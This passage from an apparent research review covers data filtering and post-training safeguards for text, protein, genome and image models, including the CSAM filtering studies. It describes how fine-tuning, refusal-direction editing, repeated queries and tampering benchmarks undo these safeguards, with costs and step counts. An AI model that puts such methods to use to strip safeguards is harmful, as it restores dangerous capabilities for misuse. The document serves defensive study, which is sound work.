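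Rathi and Radford separately tested how hard the knowledge is to put back, which the 7,000-fold slowdown does not measure. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model. For comparison, they used a model whose medical knowledge they had suppressed by unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge. Document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as unlearning, and token removal took 13 times as many. Token removal was therefore about 9 times as resistant to fine-tuning as document filtering, compared with an advantage of more than 200 times on the slowdown measure.

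After training on sample refusals, the token-filtered model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many ordinary questions. This is surprising because a model that knows little about medicine might be expected to have trouble recognising the questions it should refuse. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. That ability would not help a developer who wants the model to answer questions on one withheld subject and refuse them on another.

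### Pushing against the subject during training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) go beyond filtering and also train the model against the documents they remove. They first filter out the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, at regular intervals throughout pretraining, they add a step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

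| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest models, suppression multiplied the amount of fine-tuning needed by 20, with little loss of general ability. The advantage grew with each increase in model size, although the largest models used some different settings, so their results are not strictly comparable with the others. Performance fell most in medicine, followed by biology.

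Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Document filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million. This difference is probably mainly due to how the studies measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi track how well a model predicts medical papers, which depends partly on how such papers are usually written, and a model can learn that quickly. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts. The absolute numbers from the two studies therefore cannot be compared, and a developer who quotes a durability figure needs to say what counted as recovery.

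### Confining a capability to removable parts

All these methods rely on classifiers to find the relevant text, and the classifiers make mistakes. Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels and found that even a slightly less accurate filter was much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the model then loses more useful knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues try to reduce the effect of labelling mistakes. They train the model on the unwanted material but steer what it learns from that material into a small set of parameters that they can delete afterwards. In a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, they reserved a few parameters in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off so that the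 model learned to work without them. The rest of the text, including any biology that the labels had missed, updated all the parameters as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

This works with imperfect labels because the reserved parameters soon specialize in biology, so most of the changes caused by an unlabelled biology article happen there anyway. The researchers measured how much knowledge remains after deletion in a smaller model that learned English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or less than 1% of the unlabelled text. If a filter had missed the same fifth, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

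When models were trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for any given level of general ability, but it made training about 5 or 6% less efficient. The removal was as hard to reverse as with strict filtering, which discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well as biology. Both models needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match an unfiltered model, while a model that had undergone unlearning needed only 13 million. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning the subject took about two-thirds as much text as the unfiltered model had used to learn it. That is close to the most resistance to relearning one could hope for, though the model tested was very small.

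*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) applies the idea to several subjects at once. The model has a large core and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. When the model trains on a virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only about half the time. The developer can later delete any combination of modules, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. A hospital laboratory might get a version with the virology module, while the public gets the version with no modules.

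To compare such versions, the researchers use a compute ratio:

$$\mathrm{CR}(M, D) = \frac{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D)\big)}{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\text{base}}, D)\big)}$$

Here $\ell(M, D)$ is the loss of model $M$ on texts about subject $D$, and $M_{\text{base}}$ is an ordinary model trained on everything. $L_D$ gives the loss of $M_{\text{base}}$ at each training step, and the inverse, $L_D^{-1}$, gives the step at which $M_{\text{base}}$ reached a particular loss.

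Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.0 on virology. A version without the virology module has a loss of 2.3, which the ordinary model reached at step 60,000. The compute ratio is 60,000 divided by 100,000, or 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the version without the module is as good at virology as the ordinary model, and a ratio near 0 means it is hardly better than an untrained one.

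The compute ratio is roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown. A ratio of 0.6 corresponds to a slowdown of about 1.7, and a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a ratio of about 0.00014, so a ratio of 0.6 indicates mild forgetting by comparison. Models improve fastest early in training, so a model 60% of the way through training can already do most of what it will be able to do at the end.

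Some of this mildness comes from the test material. In a trial with children's stories, Roland and colleagues removed stories about deadlines and time limits. The ratio on such stories fell to 0.61 with a deleted module and to 0.65 with ordinary filtering, while the ratio on the retained topic stayed at 0.99 with both methods. A model trained without stories about deadlines still learns English and how stories usually go, so it predicts most of the words correctly. In larger models, more of the remaining improvement comes from knowledge of the particular subject, so removing that subject hurts performance more. The researchers saw this trend with both methods in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

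Modules did about as well as filtering on the four real subjects when every text was correctly labelled, and they took a fifth of the compute needed to train five separately filtered models. When half of the texts were labelled, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for modules and 0.85 for filtering. This difference is the best reason for a developer with poor labels to choose modules.

If the labels are good and the developer needs only a safe public version, a simpler method is to train the model on filtered data, keep a copy, and add the restricted subjects to that copy with adapters. In the study, this worked about as well as modules, except when several adapters were active together.

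Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the restricted modules before publishing the weights. It is uncertain how well this would prevent others from restoring the capability after release. Their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, and they expect an attacker with more data to recover part of the capability, as with filtering. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When a dangerous subject overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them by any method.

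The largest models yet trained this way had 8 and 32 billion parameters, according to *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026). But that work added removable parts to finished models to catch unwanted behaviour, rather than withholding knowledge during pretraining.

### The light filter on gpt-oss

The only one of these results from a widely used open-weight model is discouraging. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an existing filter for hazardous material and also cut several biology datasets by about half. As part of a worst-case test before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) compared it with o4-mini, a closed-weight OpenAI model that scores similarly on general tests but had no such cut. gpt-oss should have done worse in biology if the cut had worked, but it did about as well as its general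 ability would predict.

Wallace and colleagues also conclude, more hopefully, that an attacker may gain little by adding biology data back, since halving it had so little effect. That may be true, but it offers little reassurance if the model already contains the dangerous knowledge.

O'Brien found this result difficult to reconcile with his own and with a similar success at Anthropic. The strength of the filters may explain most of the difference. His team discarded everything that looked relevant, while OpenAI left half of the reduced datasets in place. In the experiment with English and Spanish, filtering lost much of its effect when the filter missed even a small part of the Spanish text. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini is also loose, because the two models may differ in more than their biology data. The gpt-oss result does show that a developer's statement that it filtered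 the training data is not very informative unless it includes how much of the relevant text remained.

Better models may also need less text to learn from. Rathi and Radford think filtering could become more effective as models grow, then less effective once they can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. A commenter on O'Brien's work raises a related objection, that a model that reasons well enough could work out the missing facts from general chemistry and physics. There is little evidence yet for either possibility, because the filtering experiments stop at about 7 billion parameters.

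### Protein and genome models

Filtering has had a harder test in protein language models, which learn from chains of amino acids instead of sentences. The developer hides some amino acids, and the model learns to fill them in. Scientists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. The models are small, and their developers usually publish the weights. Some developers leave viral data out of the training set as a precaution.

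Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Their widest filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins, took out 4.8% of the entries. Filtering hardly changed performance on other proteins, but it reduced performance on viral proteins, and the reduction was greater in larger models. The researchers compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the filtered models kept 99% of the gain seen without filtering.

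Filtering affected larger models more, as Rathi and Radford had found for text. But in the largest model, most of the lost performance came from a single family of viruses, the only one for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had got worse. A developer who looked only at the average would overestimate the protection against other viruses.

Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one data-centre graphics card and cost $47 to $79. Recovering smaller models cost less. The recovered models did slightly worse on other proteins, but that would matter little to someone interested in viruses.

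Withholding knowledge might still work for much larger models, but the evidence on size is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover the withheld knowledge, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed less. These results may not conflict, because Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Developers usually increase the data along with the size, so Rathi and Radford's less encouraging result is more relevant to them.

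*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures for Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes. Evo 2's training data excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Wei, Che and colleagues fine-tuned the model on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on others. After less than one hour on a single graphics card, it did as well on close relatives of the fine-tuning viruses as on harmless sequences from its original training data. On more distant relatives, it improved modestly or not at all, even after much longer training. After 29 hours of fine-tuning, the correlation between its predictions of mutations' effects and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164. Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability this gain restored.

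Both studies suggest that a filtered biological model is protected by the attacker's lack of data, because the computing needed to retrain it costs so little. Maiwald and colleagues therefore propose controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. They are somewhat encouraged that their models performed well on a family of viruses only after training on it. Their cost figures leave out finding the data, but for proteins this adds little, because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

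## Filtering the training images of an image generator

Developers of image generators also filter their training data, removing pictures instead of documents. They can remove only files already known to be illegal, or all sexual images, all images of children, or even all images of people. Broader filters can prevent more misuse, but they also do more damage to ordinary use.

### Known illegal files

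Organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation keep lists of known child sexual abuse images as hashes, short codes computed from the image files. A developer can compute the same kind of hash for every training image and discard the matches without anyone having to look at them and without taking anything away from lawful users.

LAION-5B, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, shows why this check matters. The non-profit LAION published it in 2022 as a list of links to 5.8 billion captioned pictures, after running its own filters for illegal material. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published that December, reported many hundreds of known child sexual abuse images in the collection, along with new candidates that outside parties then verified. 404 Media gave the totals as 3,226 suspected images, 1,008 of them externally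 validated. The sources included mainstream social media sites, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once. With help from the IWF and its Canadian counterpart, it checked the links against more than 16 million hashes, removed 2,236 links and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of those links were probably dead. But the limit applies only to known images, since a hash list contains only images that somebody has already reported, and Thiel had also found unlisted ones. LAION concluded that current filters are not reliable enough without hash lists.

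The clean-up did not change models that developers had already trained on the original collection. Kamachee and colleagues note that some of these models are still in common use.

### Combining lawful concepts

Before Thiel's report, researchers thought that image generators produced abusive images of children only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photos of children, according to PBS. The discovery of illegal training images added a second explanation without ruling out the first. Generators can combine concepts that never appeared together in their training images, such as stained glass and otters. If a developer removes every illegal image but keeps lawful sexual images and lawful images of children, the model could still combine the two.

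In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) derive what to filter from the US definition of CSAM, a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. The definition joins two concepts, and the developer has to filter out at least one to keep a model from combining them. Filtering out either one also removes any CSAM from the training images.

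Many companies accept this in principle. Their commitments to Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, mention models that combine adult sexual content with non-sexual images of children (Thorn, 2024). Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* uses the same wording. The companies promise to avoid or mitigate training data "with a known risk" of containing abuse material, but this does not commit them to removing either kind of lawful content. More than a year later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) still called for more companies to deal with the problem. It also warned that general filters for adult content can miss signs specific to child abuse material.

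### What the broader filters cost

Removing sexual images takes out a fairly small part of a web collection. LAION's stricter cleaned version, which leaves out most of them, has about 3% (176 million) fewer links than the original. But filtering can remove some kinds of images more than others. OpenAI reported that after it filtered sexual and violent images from DALL·E 2's training data, the resulting models sometimes drew more men and fewer women. The word "woman" had become 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reduced both changes to about 1% by giving more weight to the remaining images of the kinds that the filter had removed.

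According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI made its filters for DALL·E 3 less selective to enlarge the training set and reduce bias against images of women. The company could also rely on ChatGPT to refuse unwanted requests. A developer who publishes the weights can't rely on such a safeguard, so a loose filter carries more risk.

Removing images of children from the training data would affect anyone who wants to illustrate a picture book or a school brochure. Removing images of all people is more drastic. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier generator, GLIDE, whose developers filtered people out of the training data and then could not get it to draw any. Such filtering is probably enough to stop misuse by prompting, but few people would choose the resulting generator over its competitors.

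### Stable Diffusion 1 and 2

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, three months after the first version. The company again trained the model on part of LAION-5B, but removed adult content with LAION's classifier. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reports that Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, told users it had to block either images of children or pornographic images, because allowing both would lead to disaster. People could download either version, so their choices form a natural experiment.

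Kamachee and colleagues searched a large hosting site for images tagged with any of three sexual terms. They found at least 179,345 images made with version 1 or its derivatives and 128 made with version 2, a ratio of about 1,400 to 1. The site also held 37,075 sexual models derived from version 1 and 186 derived from version 2, a ratio of 199 to 1.

These ratios overstate the filter's effect, because people made far fewer models and images of every kind with version 2. They derived 0.49 sexual models for every ordinary one from version 1, and 0.20 from version 2. This implies roughly 76,000 ordinary models for version 1 and 930 for version 2, so ordinary models also became about 80 times rarer. Relative to ordinary models, sexual models became only about two and a half times rarer. The effect on images may have been larger. If ordinary images also fell 80-fold, sexual images fell a further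 17-fold, but Kamachee and colleagues give no count of ordinary images to check this against.

Users had several reasons to avoid version 2. It was worse at drawing celebrities and no longer imitated particular artists on request. Mostaque attributed these changes to how the new model encoded data, not to the removal of artists from the training set. Willison (2022) noted that the new text encoder made many old prompting tricks useless. But Meyer considered the pictures noticeably better.

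The filter also put people off. Kamachee and colleagues quote a user who wrote that version 2 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content" (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual). Some of these people would also have made ordinary models, so part of the 80-fold drop may be an effect of the filter that Stability AI didn't want. Researchers later got sexually explicit images from version 2, which shows that the filter was also incomplete (Creţu and colleagues cite two such studies).

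### Changing only the training images

The two versions of Stable Diffusion differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of filtering. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (*No Safe Dose*, 2026) therefore trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter generator several times, changing only the training images. They used up to about 8 million images, all made by earlier AI generators. A classifier flagged 1.2% of these as unsafe in nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence, weapons and self-harm. They removed the flagged images from one model's training set and added extra copies of them to the sets for other models.

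Each model then produced 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts intended to produce unsafe content. The table shows the share of pictures that the classifier labeled unsafe.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, harmless prompts | Unsafe outputs, hostile prompts | Unsafe outputs, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
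| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |

Removing the unsafe images, which made up 1.2% of the original training data, cut unsafe outputs from hostile prompts by about a fifth. It made no noticeable difference to safety on harmless prompts, and three standard measures of image quality and fit to the prompt showed no clear loss. Friedrich and colleagues call the increase from 1.2% unsafe training images to 20.6% unsafe outputs a "17-fold amplification", but this is misleading because the model trained on no flagged images still produced 16.6% unsafe outputs.

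The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in a set of 8 million and 26.2% in a set of 1 million. When the share stayed at 1.2%, shrinking the set from 8 million to 1 million made no statistically significant difference. Repetition probably doesn't explain the rise to 26.2%. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so each unsafe image came up about eight times as often in the smaller set, but doubling the length of training in a separate run with 0.6% unsafe images raised unsafe outputs only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

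The researchers then investigated why the filtered model still produced unsafe images. To test whether the classifier had missed some, they built a stricter dataset that excluded any image flagged by at least one of four classifiers. This removed another 14.7% of the images, but the rate of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. To test whether AI-generated training images were responsible, they trained a model on 1.5 million real web images that had passed the original filter, and the rate rose to 23.1%. Switching to a text encoder trained to suppress unsafe meanings lowered the rate to 9.6%, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary version of the same encoder.

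Friedrich and colleagues ruled out other explanations and concluded that the model probably composes unsafe pictures from individually safe ones, but they did not observe composition directly. "Unsafe" is also a broad category here. It includes pictures of weapons and disasters, which a model can put together from many harmless parts, so the 16.6% is weak evidence of how often a filtered model would produce sexual images in particular.

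Sexual content and nudity responded most strongly to the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no significant link to it. The researchers suggest that a model can learn what nudity looks like only from images of it, whereas whether a scene is humiliating depends on context. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original dataset but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 percentage points that those images added to the rate of unsafe outputs. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. A developer with limited resources should therefore start by filtering sexual images.

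Many developers seem to have filtered their training images. When Friedrich and colleagues ran their prompts on 17 open-weight generators released between 2022 and early 2026, the share of unsafe outputs rose by about 6 percentage points a year, but nudity stayed flat. The overall rise may have occurred because newer models draw everything more convincingly, including what classifiers count as unsafe.

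The same explanation may apply to a rise in unsafe outputs after fine-tuning on safe images. The researchers fine-tuned all their models on a small collection of attractive pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe, much as a developer might to improve a generator's style. Unsafe outputs from the model trained on the cleanest data rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It remained safer than the others, but its lead over the model trained on data with 9.6% unsafe images shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer who filters before training therefore has to test the model again after every later stage.

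### Finding every image of a child

Creţu and colleagues studied the other way to break up the combination, removing images of children. They chose this partly because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition covers photographs and drawings, including those that show only part of a child's body.

Having people check billions of images would be extremely expensive, so the researchers compared more than 20 automated detectors. Some estimated ages from faces, some answered questions about a picture, and others searched the caption for certain words or had a language model read it. The best detector used both the picture and its caption. In a test set of about 10,000 pictures of people, it found 93.9% of the images of children but also flagged 35% of the pictures without children. Because adults are far more common than children in the test set,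 nearly two-thirds of the pictures it flagged contained no child.

A detection rate of 94% still leaves a great many images in a large dataset. In the collection from which the test set came, about 7% of all pictures show a child. In a dataset of a billion images with the same proportion, the number that the detector misses is

$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.07 \times (1 - 0.939) \approx 4.3 \text{ million}.$$

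If the detector found 99%, it would still miss 700,000.

The researchers then trained generators on two public collections, one of 2.3 million varied pictures and one of 34.3 million pictures with faces. For each collection, they trained one model on the full collection and one on the filtered version, with all other settings the same. They trained the denoising network from scratch and, as is usual, reused an existing text encoder and image encoder. The most accurate detector would have needed an estimated 11,920 days and $23,400 to filter the larger collection, so they used a cheaper one that found 87.3% of the children. Filtering removed about 27% of each collection but left roughly 9,800 images of children in the smaller one and 519,000 in the larger.

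### Counting attempts

Testing whether these models could produce CSAM would have been illegal and unethical, so the researchers used a child wearing glasses as a proxy. The filter targets only the child, and the glasses stand in for the second concept, which remains in the training data.

They measured protection by the number of queries (attempts at generating a picture) someone would need. A filtered model may fail most of the time, but the user can try again. If one query succeeds with probability $r$, it fails with probability $1-r$, and $n$ independent queries all fail with probability $(1-r)^n$. The number of queries needed to succeed at least once with probability $a$ is therefore the smallest $n$ for which

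$$1-(1-r)^n \ge a.$$

Suppose a developer has filtered bicycles out of the training data and a user wants a 95% chance of getting a picture of one ($a = 0.95$). If half of all queries still produce a bicycle ($r = 0.5$), four queries give a 93.75% chance and five give 96.9%, so the user needs five. If the filter works much better and only one query in fifty succeeds ($r = 0.02$), the user needs 149.

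Making 149 attempts at five seconds per picture takes about 12 minutes. A hosted service might close the user's account after that many attempts at something forbidden, but someone running the model on a home computer only has to wait.

The full criterion also counts the time someone spends altering the model first. A model is secure against a given strategy if

$$t_1 + t_2 Q \ge t_{\max},$$

where $t_1$ is the time needed to alter the model, $t_2$ is the time for one query and for checking the result, and $Q$ is the number of queries. The developer chooses $t_{\max}$, which could be as long as 20 years. For a closed-weight model, developers should try to make $Q$ very large. For an open-weight one, they should aim for a $t_1$ close to the time it would take to train a new model.

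To find $r$, the researchers recruited paid raters online and asked how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses, on a scale from −3 to 3. A rating of 1 or more counted as a success. Filtering lowered the average rating by more than two points on both collections, after adjusting for differences such as picture quality. With filtering, the children in the successful pictures also looked at least seven years older on average, perhaps because the detector missed teenagers more often than small children.

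Filtering made the proxy only slightly harder to produce. A 95% chance of success took 12 queries with the filtered model from the smaller collection and 9 with the one from the larger, which means roughly 22% and 28% of queries succeeded. When a program searched for better prompts, the query counts fell to 9 and 7. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, estimates that filtered models required at most about ten more queries than unfiltered models.

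Creţu and colleagues take the lower number for the larger collection as a sign that filtering would work even less well on the billions of images that companies use. But if Friedrich and colleagues are right that the share of pictures showing children matters more than their number, the result could instead be due to the share left after filtering, which was about 2% in the larger collection and 0.6% in the smaller. Children were more common in the larger collection, and the detector used there missed twice the proportion of them. A billion-image dataset filtered with the best detector would also end up at about 0.6%, despite its 4.3 million missed images. However, Friedrich and colleagues tested nothing larger than 8 million images, and companies train for much longer, so the millions left over may still matter.

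A perfect filter would protect much better against prompting. To imitate one, the researchers tested an existing generator on a cartoon character that first appeared after the generator was trained. They tried the character's name and 20 detailed descriptions, five times each, and never got a picture of the character. However, they conclude that filtering out images of children offers no protection for open-weight models, because further training can restore even a perfectly filtered concept.

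The researchers acknowledge that the glasses proxy has limits. Its pictures all show faces, and CSAM is more complex than a child in glasses, so it might be harder to produce with a filtered model, but nobody can lawfully check. The proxy is better evidence that a filter is weak than that it is strong. If a model needed thousands of queries to produce a child in glasses, its developer still could not be sure that CSAM would be as hard to produce.

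### Changes in ordinary pictures

The researchers also checked whether filtering had worsened pictures it was not meant to prevent. A general measure of image quality changed significantly in only two cases. They then used each model to generate 50 pictures of a woman, 50 of a mother and 50 of a playground, subjects that often appear alongside children.

The model trained on the filtered face collection had more trouble drawing playgrounds. This is probably because every picture in that collection contains a face and most faces on a playground belong to children, so the filter removed most of the playgrounds. The smaller collection has many pictures without people, and the model trained on it drew playgrounds as well as before. Both filtered models drew mothers who looked older. The one trained on faces also produced more paintings and other stylised pictures when asked for a woman or a mother.

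Some of this damage might have come from the many pictures that the detector flagged by mistake. The researchers therefore trained two more models on pictures filtered by detectors that made fewer false alarms but missed slightly more children. On the face collection, mothers no longer looked older and women no longer looked more stylised. On the smaller collection, new problems appeared, with fewer recognisable playgrounds and more stylised mothers. Better detectors would reduce the side effects but probably not remove them. More training data may help with playgrounds, but Creţu and colleagues expect the shifts in how people look to persist, because a filter removes some kinds of picture more often than others, however large the collection.

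### How much filtering is worth

Kamachee and colleagues regard Stable Diffusion 2 as a success for filtering, while Creţu said of her own results that filtering makes images of children harder to generate "but not hard enough to stop a determined user". Both can be right, because Kamachee and colleagues counted what people actually made, while Creţu measured what someone could make by persisting. A safeguard that a determined user can get past with ten more attempts may still discourage a teenager acting on impulse.

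Stability AI also used a different filter. It removed sexual images, whereas Creţu and colleagues removed images of children, so the latter's query counts do not show how well a filter for sexual images would work. Friedrich and colleagues' results suggest that sexual content is one of the better targets. Removing it also makes intimate imagery of adults harder to produce, which removing images of children does not. The main argument for removing images of children is that lawful sexual images remain available to adults who want them. Some users objected to losing these after the release of version 2. The Decoder quotes a moderator of one online group who argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything.

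The low hosting-site counts are weak support for the optimistic reading, because they show only that people preferred an easier model when they had one. Mostaque answered his critics by pointing out that they could fine-tune version 2 on sexual images. Few of them did, but they had little reason to, since version 1 was free, could already make such images and had many tools available for it. Without version 1, more people might have worked on altering version 2, and one good altered copy would have been enough for everyone else. The counts therefore don't show how long it would take people to undo the filtering if a filtered model were the best available.

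As with text, a developer's announcement that it has filtered its data means little without details. Kamachee and colleagues identified the open-weight video model most popular for sexual content. Its developer said on releasing it that all the training data had been scored and filtered for such material, but did not say how strict the filter was or how much it removed, and did not reply when the researchers asked.

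## Suppressing a capability after training

A developer whose trained model has a dangerous ability can still change the weights before publishing them. This takes much less computation than retraining from scratch on filtered data. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, put retraining Stable Diffusion 2.1 on filtered images at 150,000 GPU-hours, whereas some methods for removing a concept from an existing image generator take minutes.

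Safeguards added after training tend not to last. According to Casper and colleagues, designers often report that their safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands or even tens of thousands of examples. When outsiders test them, most fail within dozens of training steps (updates of the weights), and the best last for several hundred.

### Refusal training

Refusal training is the most common safeguard built into a language model's weights. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until refusing becomes the more probable response. The model keeps its knowledge, and it usually refuses some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

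As a language model processes a request, each of its layers computes numbers called activations. Earlier research traced refusals largely to a single pattern in the activations, and found that editing the weights to remove this pattern stops the model from refusing. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) of Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, tested whether a developer could prepare for such an edit. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse questions on invented facts about film directors, and trained some copies to refuse even with the pattern missing. After the edit, these copies still refused at least 89% of the questions, while copies with ordinary refusal training refused none. But fine-tuning defeated both kinds of training. At the first check, after eight steps, every copy refused at most 20% of the questions.

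Larger comparisons are no more encouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight language models, with 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a badly damaged model is of little use. (Without this condition, one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.) Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion.

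### Unlearning and circuit breaking

Unlearning targets the knowledge itself. A widely tested method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disturbs the activations that the model computes when it reads about the unwanted subject. In simplified form, it minimises

$$L = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2.$$

Here $x_f$ is text on the subject to forget, $x_r$ is text on subjects to retain, $h$ gives the model's activations at a chosen layer, and $h_0$ gives those of an untouched copy. The direction $u$ is random but fixed, $c$ sets how far the activations should move along it, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retained subjects count. The left-hand term is small when all text on the unwanted subject produces the same meaningless activations, and the right-hand term is small when the model processes text on the retained subjects as before.

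Circuit breaking also changes the activations for harmful requests, but it makes them as unlike the original ones as possible (geometrically, at right angles to them) rather than moving them towards a random target. It does this so that the model cannot continue as it would have done.

Both methods do little harm to ordinary ability. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied RMU to an 8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on four-option questions used as a proxy for dangerous biology knowledge fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 67.3% to 65.8%. But after 26 separate fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, accuracy on the biology questions averaged 64.9%.

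Circuit breaking barely changed the model's conversation rating, which was 8.0 compared with 8.1. But after fine-tuning, 84.8% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the same model with refusal training alone.

It is also hard to decide how far unlearning should go. Proud and Fram tried to make a model forget the programming language Perl while keeping Python and Bash. When they edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems the model solved declined slowly, then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% between steps 367 and 373. In three of five further runs, the model lost too much of its Bash ability before its Perl ability had declined enough. When they added Bash to the retained material, this happened in all five runs.

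Editing one layer was less damaging, and in all five runs there was a point where the model's Perl performance had fallen enough without unacceptable harm to the other languages. But fine-tuning on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance.

Gentle edits can also be lost when the model is saved. Developers usually train with 32-bit numbers but publish the weights in a 16-bit format, and rounding cancels any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. In some of Proud and Fram's runs, unlearning lowered the log-probability of correct Perl code, but the drop was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the version they had trained. Developers therefore need to test the exact file they will publish. Rounding can also cancel a gentle attack, but it is not a defence because stronger attacks survive it.

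### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make safeguards last by attacking the model during training. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the program fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker might, measures how the attacked version handles the forbidden subject, and uses the result to adjust the weights from before the attack. After 750 rounds, the same kinds of attack should achieve much less. The objective is

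$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model still does badly on the forbidden subject, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model before the attack still does well on everything else. The two $\lambda$s set the balance.

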